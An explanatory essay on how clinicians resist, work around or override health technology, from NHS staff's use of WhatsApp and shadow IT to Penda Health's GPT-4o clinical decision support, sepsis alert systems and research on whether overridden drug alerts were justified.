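In Britain's National Health Service, the official tools for reaching a colleague were pagers, landlines and fax machines. Clinicians turned to WhatsApp, a free messaging app that most already had on their phones. Fierce Healthcare's *Many UK doctors, nurses use unsecured personal smartphones for work* covered an early survey at five London hospital sites. About 280 doctors and 564 nurses completed it, roughly one in seven of those invited. A third of the doctors sent patient-related information to colleagues through messaging apps, and 72% wanted a secure way to send it. People who like using their phones at work were probably more likely to answer, so the true shares may have been lower.

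When Morgan (2017), a doctor, wrote the essay *WhatsApp Doc?* for the BMJ's website, official advice was not to send confidential information by WhatsApp. He accepted that the app had risks but pointed out that so did the equipment he used every day, which included Windows 98. He wrote that restricting such apps was fine if the NHS supplied a "viable alternative", but that until it did, people would go on using whatever worked.

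In 2018 the mobile technology company CommonTime, which had a commercial interest in the subject, commissioned a survey of more than 800 NHS staff in England. According to Clinical Services Journal's *NHS staff punished as 500,000 rely on instant messaging at work*, 43% said they relied on consumer messaging apps for work. Three-quarters of users had concerns about confidentiality, but nearly a third of staff thought that care would suffer without the apps. More than one in 50 said they had faced disciplinary action for using them, rising to 9.4% among those aged 18 to 24. The overall figure represents only around 20 people in the sample, but colleagues who hear about the punishments have a reason to keep quiet about their own use.

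The same article stated that NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, did not permit the apps. CommonTime then sent freedom of information requests to England's acute hospital trusts, and the 136 that answered had varying policies. Clinical Services Journal's *Research* reported that 58% had no policy to discourage consumer messaging, 56% gave staff no approved alternative, and only 17 trusts had banned it outright. Most of the use therefore can't have been a reaction to a ban. It fits Morgan's explanation better, since more than half of the trusts had left a gap that the app filled. Comparing the 17 trusts that had bans with the rest would show whether banning made things better or worse, but 800 people spread across England are too few for that.

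National bodies had already begun to soften their position. Digital Health's *Information Governance Alliance drafts guidelines for instant messaging use* set out in full a February 2018 draft of new guidance, which said that clinicians could share clinical information by instant message if they kept identifiable details to a minimum. The final version followed in November. Its main conditions, listed in NHS England's *Instant messaging services a “vital part of the NHS toolkit”* (2018), were that staff choose an app that met the NHS encryption standard, hide notifications on a locked screen, let nobody else use the phone, copy any advice into the patient's record and then delete the messages. Computer Weekly's *NHS issues guidance for instant messaging use in acute settings* reports that staff were to use a standalone app such as WhatsApp only where their employer did not provide a "suitable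 alternative". That was close to what Morgan had asked for a year earlier.

Some use stayed hidden even where the employer had given conditional permission. At the start of the pandemic, NHS Lanarkshire in Scotland made WhatsApp available for basic information only. One of its teams set up a WhatsApp group on 24 March 2020, and over the next two years members posted at least 533 entries that included patients' names, according to the *Reprimand* issued by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. In its public statement, the ICO (2023) found that 26 staff had access and that they had adopted the app for this purpose "without the organisation's knowledge". This is the clearest example in either case of an employer losing both control and knowledge of a tool's use, and it began with partial permission rather than a refusal.

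### Who objected, and who went around the rules

Staff in both cases went outside the rules mainly because the official way of working did not suit the job. Neither case shows one group's objections causing another group to do this. In the barcode hospitals, the nurses who rejected the official procedure were the same people who worked around it, and no nurses' union had blocked a better scanner. In the NHS, employers had banned the messaging app or failed to offer an alternative, and no medical college had kept a secure one out.

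The WhatsApp story includes something like a professional objection. In Digital Health's *Restricting doctors use of WhatsApp is pointless* (2024), the junior doctor Matt Farrier and his father Martin, a consultant paediatrician, recall that middle-aged doctors raised security concerns when they discovered that younger colleagues were using the app. The middle-aged doctors soon found it so useful that they joined the groups. This is an anecdote from two enthusiasts, but in it the objection neither stopped the practice nor caused it.

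Those who think resistance backfires can answer that the reason for the gap makes little difference to the person facing it. A doctor with nine letters to write has no approved chatbot whether a committee refused it or the IT department never bought one. This inference is reasonable, and it is the best link between these cases and the dispute over AI. But the doctor may respect her colleagues' reasons more than a manager's ban, particularly if they have told her what the product got wrong. If so, professional objections would lead fewer people to use unapproved chatbots on their phones than an employer's block would.

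The inference also applies only to tools that staff want and can find a substitute for. When UC Davis dropped the BioButton, nurses could not have brought in their own chest sensors, and Kaiser's advice nurses had no reason to want their own copy of the software that scored their empathy. Resistance is much more likely to push staff toward unsupervised use when a tool drafts letters or answers clinical questions, because a consumer chatbot does both.

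An Irish study gives a rough idea of how much an official tool can reduce unapproved use. In *Effects of Introducing a Secure Web-based Messenger Application for Communication*, Corbett, Chapman and colleagues (2019) surveyed two groups of newly qualified hospital doctors a few months apart. The first group had no approved app, and all 30 said WhatsApp was their team's main means of communication. The second group had an approved app called Medxnote and was offered training, and 25 of 31 said the same. The share who exchanged identifiable clinical images by messaging app fell further, from 93% to 55%.

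If the approved app caused the whole change, the lack of an official tool explained about two-fifths of the image sharing and only a fifth of the teams' reliance on WhatsApp. The app's effect could be smaller, because the European Union's new data protection law came into force between the two surveys and Corbett and colleagues could not separate the two effects. A better product could have a larger effect, since the hospital intended Medxnote only for information that did not identify patients. Most of the teams kept using WhatsApp after they had an alternative.

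### Shadow systems that became official

Defenders of shadow systems reply that some of these systems improve care, and that organisations later adopt the good ones. After the Westminster attack in 2017, offers of help from staff overloaded the people coordinating emergency care. When fire destroyed Grenfell Tower in London a few months later, Helgi Johannsson, a consultant anaesthetist, used a messaging group to arrange which staff should come in and where they should go. He told NHS England that this "vastly improved" the care his hospital could provide, and he later helped review the 2018 guidance. Nobody measured the improvement, and arranging a rota carries less risk than sending a patient's scans, but pagers would probably have worked less well.

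Researchers have found the same pattern elsewhere. *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms* describes how a workaround can spread to co-workers and become official practice if the organisation has a way to consider it. Koppel and colleagues suspected that some barcode workarounds had become "best practices" before the researchers arrived, in which case their study would have missed them. In the Klotz review, a third of the works mention productivity gains from staff running their own systems, and a third mention security and privacy risks.

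If unapproved use shows an employer what its staff need, driving people to their own tools has some benefit. A hospital may even learn that it refused a product it should have approved. The NHS never fully accepted WhatsApp, though. *Instant messaging*, a notice to staff from the English trust Mersey Care, still forbids them to share confidential information on WhatsApp and directs them to Microsoft Teams, which the trust can control.

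A hospital can only adopt a tool it knows about. WhatsApp was fairly easy to notice, because a messaging group needs members and doctors like Morgan defended the app in print under their own names. Even so, the Lanarkshire group ran for two years with 26 members. A doctor who drafts her letters with a chatbot at home needs no one else to take part, so her hospital is less likely to find out how well the chatbot works and whether to adopt it or stop its use.

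## The case that objections should be used to redesign the tool

The third view in this dispute is that resistance is valuable mainly because it gives organizations a chance to fix the tool. A hospital gets that chance when a doctor complains openly, but not when she quietly uses a chatbot at home instead. On this view, an objection is a sign that the tool fits badly with the work, and whether it prevents harm, drives AI use elsewhere or changes nothing depends on how managers and developers respond.

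Sides (2025), in *Resistance to Change as a Diagnostic Insight*, makes a similar argument about AI in British primary care, calling resistance a "diagnostic signal". The paper is based on interviews with six experts on resistance to change, so it does little to test this view. Cases where staff objected and someone responded are more informative.

### Complaints that hide other complaints

*Power, politics, and MIS implementation* (1983), by the management researcher M. Lynne Markus, compares three explanations of why people resist management information systems, the software that gives managers figures on their business. The cause may be something in the people themselves, bad system design, or the way the design interacts with the organisation. The first explanation suggests training or persuasion, and the second suggests better software. Markus favoured the third, in which case neither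 remedy may help, because a system that works perfectly can still take something away from the people who use it.

*Power, Politics and MIS Implementation* (Markus, 1980), the working paper behind the article, describes a financial system at the Golden Triangle Corporation, a large chemical company. Accountants in each division had kept their own records and sent summaries to head office, so they could explain anything unusual before anyone else saw it. From 1975 they had to enter every transaction into a database that the corporate accountants controlled. They rightly complained that the system was inefficient. It often broke down, and its reports came late. One division maintained its old ledgers alongside the new system for two years, until somebody took the ledgers away.

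By March 1978 the company had moved the system to a larger computer, cut the downtime and simplified data entry. A year later, the divisional accountants had grudgingly accepted it for bookkeeping but still resisted using it to analyse profits. Markus concluded that they objected to losing control of the figures, which no technical repair could restore.

Fixing the flaw that professionals report in an AI tool may not resolve their objection to it. One of Kaiser's advice nurses complained that the software scoring her empathy graded nurses wrongly, but a more accurate version might have bothered her just as much.

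### One product at two hospitals

Lapointe and Rivard (2005), in *A multilevel model of resistance to information technology implementation*, break resistance into five parts: what people do, who does it, what they are resisting, what they feel is under threat, and the conditions they start from. What people are resisting can change as a project goes on, as it did at hospitals the pair studied, where doctors had to start ordering tests and treatments by computer.

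At a community hospital, a new system took as much as two extra hours of a doctor's day. A second module required doctors to type orders they used to give aloud, and nurses began refusing spoken ones. The doctors now objected that the system was hurting their standing with the nurses, but managers responded by adjusting its features. The board then barred six doctors from admitting patients because they refused to use it. Some doctors resigned, the emergency department could no longer function, and the provincial health ministry dismissed the chief executive. Only a quarter of the system's functions stayed in use.

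A university hospital bought the same software. Its junior doctors thought the pharmacy module endangered patients and said they would go back to paper. Managers withdrew the module for improvement and relaxed the schedule, and four years after the project began, everyone was using the system. At a third hospital, which had chosen different software, managers threatened to give the surgeons' beds to more cooperative doctors. Other doctors joined the surgeons in leaving the beds empty, and within a year the hospital had withdrawn the system from the surgical units.

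The first two hospitals are good evidence for the third view because the same product failed at one and succeeded at the other. But they are only two hospitals, and they differed in other ways. Staff at the university hospital were keen from the start, while doctors at the community hospital put little effort into learning the system.

In later work covering 137 episodes of resistance, the pair sorted managers' responses into inaction, acknowledgment, rectification (fixing what people object to) and dissuasion (talking or pressuring them out of objecting). The largest AI example combines rectification and dissuasion.

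### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) is a study of Penda's introduction of AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check clinicians' notes and decisions during a visit. OpenAI paid for the study, and seven of its staff co-wrote the paper.

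In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. When Penda audited 100 cases, it rated the advice 4 or 5 out of 5 in 85 of them and found no unsafe advice in any.

Penda rebuilt the tool so that it ran automatically whenever a clinician finished a section of the record. A green tick meant no concerns. A yellow bell meant a moderate concern, which the clinician could open or ignore. A red pop-up meant a safety-critical problem, which the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing but did not have to act on by changing the decision.

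Penda made many changes after testing the tool with clinicians. It had first tried running the checks when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the checks earlier. Red alerts also appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda set a more lenient threshold for these while keeping missing vital signs red. The history alerts had not been unreasonable, but Penda relaxed them because following them would have changed how its clinicians worked too much. That change may have lowered the quality of care somewhat.

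After the launch, clinicians' feedback helped Penda stop the tool from recommending tests its clinics did not have. Penda's staff also watched clinicians at work and found that advice was arriving too late to be useful, so they rewrote the software to return it in under three seconds on average.

Between January 30 and April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to about half its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. The study covers 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians and 15 clinics. For clinicians without access, the software ran silently so Penda could see which alerts they would have received.

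Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in any category was still red. The rate began at 35 to 40% both for clinicians who had the tool and for those who didn't, so showing clinicians the alerts was making little difference. In March Penda started what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and managers praised those who used the tool well. Penda also told clinicians their own left-in-red rates and which decile they fell in among their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the rest.

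Independent doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how many fewer errors they found among clinicians who had it.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests ordered | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

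The first-month reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could also be due to chance. The study was too small to detect an effect of that size. A randomised trial of AI Consult followed in 2026.

### Repair and persuasion together

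Korom and colleagues treat the larger reductions after February as evidence for active deployment. But Penda had spent February speeding up the software and adjusting its alerts, so clinicians in March had a better tool as well as a coach. Nobody can tell from these figures how much each contributed. The improvement between the two periods is also uncertain. Judging by the published ranges, the difference between the 4.3% and 12.7% reductions in treatment errors falls just short of statistical significance, and the reduction in errors involving tests got slightly smaller.

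Some of the early "resistance" had causes other than refusal. Red alerts did not appear reliably in the first weeks. In one case, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool issued several red alerts, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Other clinicians wrote up visits after the patient had gone to collect medicines, when advice about the prescription was too late. A manager who looked only at the left-in-red rate could have mistaken all of this for stubbornness. This supports the third view, since Penda found the causes by asking clinicians and watching them work.

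The ratings have a weakness too, because the doctors judged written records and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end. Part of the improvement, particularly in history-taking, may be better documentation of the same care. However, clinicians with the tool also spent longer on visits, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0, and the extra time seems to have been spent on visits with many alerts.

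### Sepsis alerts that staff answered

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) to warn staff that a patient may have sepsis. It replaced an alert that one physician called "irritating" because it kept telling him to reorder a blood test, even after he had said the patient did not have sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 doctors and nurses at one hospital that used TREWS. The staff valued being able to question the developers and adjust the alerts to their own patients. Few knew how the model worked, but this didn't deter them from using it.

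The most important change was to make TREWS wait for a sign that an organ was failing before it sent an alert. Clinicians wanted to check a warning by looking at the patient, which they could not do if it came before any symptoms. The developers gave up some early warning, the usual selling point of such systems, so that staff would take the alerts seriously.

Staff at five hospitals evaluated 89% of TREWS's 31,591 alerts over two years, 73% of them within three hours. Henry and colleagues report that users of most systems respond to only 6 to 45% of alerts, unless the hospital employs people specifically to handle them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one health system using Epic's sepsis model acknowledged 13% of alerts in 2023. Mirugwe thinks building TREWS with clinicians was a major reason for its success, but notes that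 the two products also differed in their training data, their definition of what to predict and the support they had from hospitals.

Very engaged users can still reject most of what a tool flags. For example, staff confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated.

It is harder to show that answering the alerts saved lives. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an 18.7% lower death rate, after adjustment for how ill they were. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that patients who waited longer may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team, which could have harmed them with or without an alert. Staff also dismissed alerts more often for sepsis patients with complex or unusual symptoms, who may be harder to treat, and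 this could explain some of the difference.

That comparison also includes only patients who had sepsis, so every dismissal in it was a mistake. It leaves out the thousands of alerts that staff may have been right to reject. A fairer test compares care with and without the alerts, regardless of who responds to them. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies of various systems and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. This is encouraging for sepsis alerts in general, but it doesn't show that involving clinicians in their design lowered the risk.

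### When the objectors and the patients want different things

Clinicians, administrators and data scientists at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina worked together to design how staff would use Sepsis Watch, a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis over the next four hours, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI on the Front Lines*, which examined 15 AI tools at Duke, reports that emergency clinicians objected to Duke's sepsis tool because they wanted to keep the final say on the diagnosis and to order tests and drugs themselves. The developers left those tasks to the clinicians and had the tool help with work the clinicians cared about less.

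Another Duke tool failed within three weeks. It identified heart attack patients who did not need intensive care, which would have improved their care and freed intensive care beds. But emergency doctors had to enter the data and gained nothing from it. "We don't need a tool to tell us how to do our job," one said. The doctors were right about the workload, but their objection was not evidence that the tool's advice was bad for patients.

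Sometimes the right fix is to change the organisation. Duke created a new job for a clinician who checked a kidney disease tool's alerts first, so that family doctors received fewer of them. In *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, Modi (2026) argues more generally that AI decision support changes who does what and who decides, so hospitals should treat it as an organisational problem more than a technological one.

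Redesigning a tool can also make it lose much of its value. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a clothing retailer whose buyers rejected software that advised them on what to stock. The developers instead built a tool for marking down unsold clothes. People used it, but it was worth much less to the company. In a hospital, a similar change could deprive patients of the benefits of useful advice because staff disliked receiving it.

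### When coaching discourages good refusals

Penda's coaching shows the most serious weakness in the third view, which is that an organisation may think it is responding to objections when it is really training people to stop objecting. Penda had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, so it had some basis for pushing clinicians to follow the alerts. But its measure counted every alert left in red as a failure, including any that a clinician had been right to refuse.

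The tool probably gave quite a few false alarms. Across both groups, the reviewing doctors found no treatment error in about 32% of visits where the treatment check stayed red. For tests, they found errors in 29% of visits left in red and 31% of those left in green, so the colour was almost no guide to whether there was an error. These figures are rough, because two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

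Suppose two clinicians each receive 100 red alerts about treatment, 32 of them unfounded. One follows the 68 good alerts and rejects the rest, while the other follows all 100. Penda's ranking would place the clinician who followed all 100 higher.

By the end of the study, the best-ranked clinicians had a left-in-red rate of zero. They could have reached it without following bad advice, because a clinician could add the reason for a decision to the notes and the software would check again. Adding a reason did not always work, and one clinician complained that the tool marked injections red "even after documenting that my patient vomits everything". Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits whose first check was red also fell, from 45% to 35%. This may be because they became better clinicians, as Korom and colleagues suggest, or because they learned to write notes that the software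 would pass.

Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors overall, and the reviewing doctors found no type of error that was more common among them. If coaching discouraged some justified refusals, the good advice that clinicians accepted apparently outweighed the harm. But total errors can fall even while clinicians catch fewer of the tool's mistakes, and the study did not measure how often they rejected wrong alerts before and after the coaching. A habit of accepting red alerts would do more damage if Penda later switched to a worse model or the tool began to fail in a new way.

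Clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates slipped back towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suggest that they may have been "generally disengaged". Some probably were, but others may have had good reasons. The third view implies that Penda should have asked them. Sides warns that managers could dismiss resistance when it is inconvenient, and that opponents could use the language of constructive dissent to stall useful tools. Penda could guard against both by having senior clinicians review a sample of the alerts that staff refused. It could then correct the tool where the refusals were right and coach staff only where they were wrong.

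## Are professionals right when they override drug alerts?

For more than twenty years, researchers have asked experts to review samples of overridden drug alerts, as Penda could do with its refused advice. The experts usually find that most overrides were justified. This is weaker evidence of good judgment than it sounds, because most drug alerts don't matter to the patient in question, and a prescriber who dismissed all of them unread would usually be right too.

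### How reviewers judge an override

Researchers use the software's log to count how many alerts appeared and how often prescribers overrode them. They then review only a sample of the overrides, often a few hundred, because reading patients' records is slow. A group of doctors, pharmacists and sometimes nurses uses guidelines and clinical experience to write criteria for judging overrides of each type of alert. Reviewers, usually two, apply the criteria to each patient's record and discuss any case they disagree on.

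*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) applied this method to alerts about drugs that are risky for patients with weak kidneys. The reviewers checked six months of kidney tests, whether the notes supported the doctor's stated reason, and whether the patient had already tried a substitute. Most of the overrides they judged appropriate involved kidney function that had dipped briefly or was close to the drug's limit.

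Reviewers tend to agree on whether an override was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies, in which agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But this shows only that reviewers applied the criteria consistently, and the criteria can be wrong or out of date. Nearly half the kidney overrides that Cho and colleagues analysed by drug involved metformin, a diabetes medicine, and reviewers judged only 31% of those appropriate. In 2016 the FDA relaxed its advice to allow metformin for some patients with moderately weak kidneys, so reviewers today would probably judge more of them appropriate.

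A record also leaves out what the doctor knew but didn't write down, and it can't show whether she read the alert. Even when an override is justified, the care that follows may be unsafe. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined whether doctors did what they had promised when they overrode an interaction alert. Doctors said they would "monitor as recommended" in 121 justified overrides, but the monitoring took place in only 43. Across all kinds of promises, 43% of the overrides in the sample were both justified and followed by the promised action.

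Most of these studies review only the alerts that doctors overrode, not the ones they accepted, and this is their most serious limitation. They therefore measure what share of overrides were justified, but not the catch rate or the false rejection rate.

### From 29% to 100%

Prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, and experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and from 0% to 95% for interaction alerts. The range for interaction alerts is too wide to support any general statement about whether doctors are right to override them.

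Two of the studies cover the same 36 primary care practices in the Boston area over the same three years, 2009 to 2011. Reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 overrides of interaction alerts appropriate, but only 29.4% of 289 overrides of kidney alerts. Since the practices and the record system were the same, most of the gap must come from the alerts and the reviewers' criteria. The doctors' usual reason for overriding a kidney alert was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and about four in five of these prescriptions were renewals. Reviewers accepted that reason in 32% of cases. Past tolerance is fairly good evidence that a patient can take two drugs together, but it is worse evidence about the kidneys, which can decline while the prescription stays the same.

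The interaction figure comes from an unusual group, because the researchers sampled only the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. This may have skewed the figure less than one would expect, since Cho and colleagues found that reviewers judged 28.4% of overrides by frequent overriders of kidney alerts appropriate, compared with 31.6% for other prescribers. The health system in the interaction study had also spent years removing unimportant interaction alerts, so the remaining ones were more likely to matter.

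At the other extreme, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul, including ones that doctors had apparently accepted, and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. This rate doesn't represent all of the hospital's alerts, because the researchers left out interaction alerts and picked 20 kinds that doctors often overrode, expecting them to be poor. Their reviewers also agreed with each other much less than those in the Boston studies.

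Because this study included accepted alerts, it gives both of the missing rates. Doctors overrode 340 of the 354 irrelevant alerts, a catch rate of 96%, and 15 of the 28 relevant ones, a false rejection rate of 54%. The records showed that many doctors who seemed to accept an alert ordered the same drug again within 48 hours, and these counts treat those cases as overrides. The log alone recorded only 200 of the 382 alerts as overridden, and the share that were relevant was almost the same among those (7.0%) as among the rest (7.7%), so doctors appeared unable to tell relevant alerts from irrelevant ones.

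The Seoul doctors could tell to some extent which alerts mattered, but they still dismissed more than half of those that did. Reviewers judged their responses appropriate in 353 of the 382 cases, compared with 354 if they had dismissed every alert.

A drug alert can be correct but irrelevant to the patient. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) examined the alert software at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany after the hospital had switched off most of its types of check. Pharmacists assessed 647 alerts, nearly all of which the software classed as severe. They found 535 correct, but only 105 relevant to the patient. For example, the software rightly warned that the blood pressure drug candesartan and the diuretic spironolactone can together raise potassium, but the pharmacists counted the warning as irrelevant if the patient's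 potassium was normal. The software also raised 28 alerts about products that contain very little potassium, such as a laxative.

Figures from Bauer and colleagues suggest that doctors at Erlangen could ignore about five in six of these alerts without missing anything, although the study did not examine overrides. Following the alerts would not have been enough to keep patients safe, because 158 of the 244 problems that pharmacists raised with doctors on ward rounds had nothing to do with an alert.

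### What a high override rate means

If doctors override 95% of drug alerts, they may be careless, or the alerts may be useless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) found that doctors at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts. About 80% of the alerts were for duplicate drugs. A doctor prescribing nine milligrams of warfarin, a blood thinner, had to combine tablets of different strengths, and the software could flag each one as a duplicate. That suggests useless alerts. But when doctors typed a reason for an override, 68% of the entries were nonsense such as "CCCC", which suggests that they were not giving the alerts much thought.

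Figures from several studies show that the override rate is a poor guide to whether the overrides were right. The intensive care rows come from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The dose figures come from *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018).

| Alerts | Share overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Source |
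|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients, intensive care | 2.3% | 14.3% | Poly and colleagues |
| Drug interactions, primary care | 60.2% | 68.2% | *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* |
| Kidney risk, primary care | 78.2% | 29.4% | Cho and colleagues |
| High doses, intensive care | 93.0% | 88.8% | Wong and colleagues |
| All types, two Saudi hospitals | 95.2% | 79.5% | Alsaidan and colleagues |
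| Kidney risk, intensive care | 97.1% | 87.5% | Poly and colleagues |

The Saudi appropriateness figure comes from 307 overrides in which rare alert types were heavily represented, so it is not the hospitals' overall rate.

Doctors in intensive care overrode almost every kidney alert and were mostly right, while their few overrides of alerts about older patients were mostly wrong. Doctors accept alerts that are usually good, so the remaining overrides include a larger share of mistakes. A manager who used the override rate to find bad judgment would have focused on the kidney alerts, even though most of those overrides were right.

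The override rate also changes with the software. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) examines three months at the same hospital before and after it replaced its home-built record system with a commercial one. The number of overridden alerts rose from 1,030 to 5,535, and the override rate for interaction alerts rose from 72.9% to 97.0%. The hospital had tuned the old alerts for years and lost most of that work in the move. The new system also showed all the alerts together when doctors signed their orders, so they could dismiss several at once. The comparison is inexact because the old system's rate excluded the most dangerous combinations, which it blocked outright, and minor ones, which it showed only as information. Even so, it seems unlikely that the hospital's doctors became that much more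 careless in four years.

Alert fatigue links the two explanations, because useless alerts can make doctors careless. The review *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing* treats this as a signal detection problem, in which software set to catch more dangerous prescriptions usually flags more harmless ones too. At the Boston hospital, the override rate also rose for warnings about drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm. Wong and colleagues would have expected the two systems to be similar for these warnings, so they take the rise as a sign of fatigue.

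The overrides of allergy alerts in Alabama may reflect advanced alert fatigue. Masud and colleagues found that prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts when the patient's recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, such as anaphylaxis, and 98.9% when it was not. A doctor who weighed each alert would presumably treat past anaphylaxis differently from past nausea. But no expert reviewed these overrides, and many may have been right. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and in 70% the patient had received the prescribed drug before.

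Some doctors who override a warning still take part of its advice. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* (Simona, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) followed 154 patients in Geneva whose doctors had overridden a high-risk warning about heart rhythm. Within a week, 138 of them had an electrocardiogram, the test that would reveal the problem. Doctors changed the drugs of only three patients, all of whom had dangerously abnormal readings on tests prompted by the alert. The alert may have made no difference for the other patients, since the study had no comparison group and this risk was listed as the reason for only five of the tests.

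### What happened to the patients

Only five studies in the review by Poly and colleagues looked at harm. One followed patients in Boston intensive care units and found 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an adverse event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override.

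This study is the best evidence that reviewers can identify which overrides matter, but it doesn't show that the overrides caused the harm. Reviewers are more likely to call an override inappropriate when the patient is fragile, for example with failing kidneys, and fragile patients have more adverse events anyway. For nearly all the events in the study, the reviewers could not rule out a cause other than the drug.

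The study of high-dose alerts in the table reports a similar pattern, with 5.0 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. But these rates count only orders that reached the patient, and only 20 of the 159 inappropriately overridden orders did. The rate of 5.0 therefore reflects a single patient, who became confused on a dose of an antibiotic that was too high for damaged kidneys. Wong and colleagues call the difference statistically significant, but Fisher's exact test comparing one event in 20 with ten in 791 gives a p-value of about 0.24, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

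Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or the prescribers themselves later caught the 139 inappropriate orders that never reached a patient. Some would have been hard to miss, since 15 of the overridden alerts concerned apparent typing errors such as an extra zero. Hospital staff often have another chance to stop an error after a wrong override. In primary care, fewer people see a prescription before the patient takes the drug, so the low score for kidney alerts there is more worrying.

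Ten of the 11 adverse events in the dose study followed overrides that reviewers considered appropriate. Those overrides were far more common than inappropriate ones, and drugs can harm patients even when the decision to prescribe them is sound. Doctors would have prevented at most one of the 11 events by obeying every alert that reviewers thought they should have.

Harm was also rare in the hospital's other studies. An earlier study, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), started from more than 47,000 overridden alerts and identified seven adverse drug events. Wong and colleagues checked 43 cases in which patients had received two drugs that the new software listed as never to be combined. They found no harm, but 43 cases are too few to rule out a rare, fatal reaction.

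Alerts can do some good even if doctors dismiss most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies and found that alerts improved prescribing in 58. Few studies measured what happened to patients, but seven of those that did found a benefit, including a Dutch randomised trial in which alerts reduced dangerous drug combinations and shortened stays in intensive care. Most of the 69 studies were of poor quality.

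### An alert that was almost impossible to override

If some overrides are dangerous, a hospital could block them. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial that began in August 2006 and was published in 2010. They chose warfarin and Bactrim, the antibiotic that Duvefelt prescribed, because taking them together makes serious bleeding much more likely. Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine.

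Nearly 2,000 clinicians at two hospitals took part. For half of them, the software blocked the second drug and displayed a warning that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". For the others, a pharmacist phoned to warn them, as was normal practice. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) calls the new alert "nearly" a hard stop because clinicians could get around it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was needed to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They gave the pneumonia reason for only seven alerts.

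The block reduced immediate reordering. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 cases in the other group where the alert would have appeared. Given the reordering in Seoul, some clinicians may well have tried again later. The effect also declined after the first three months.

The university's ethics board at first rejected the trial because it was so sure the block would work that it thought withholding it from the other group would be unethical. About six months into the trial, the board stopped it because four patients in the group with the block had not received treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, was never given it to prevent infection. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. Strom and Schinnar report that the patients'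 records showed no infection or blood clot caused by the delays. The alerts in that group involved only 52 patients, so about one in 13 had treatment delayed or missed.

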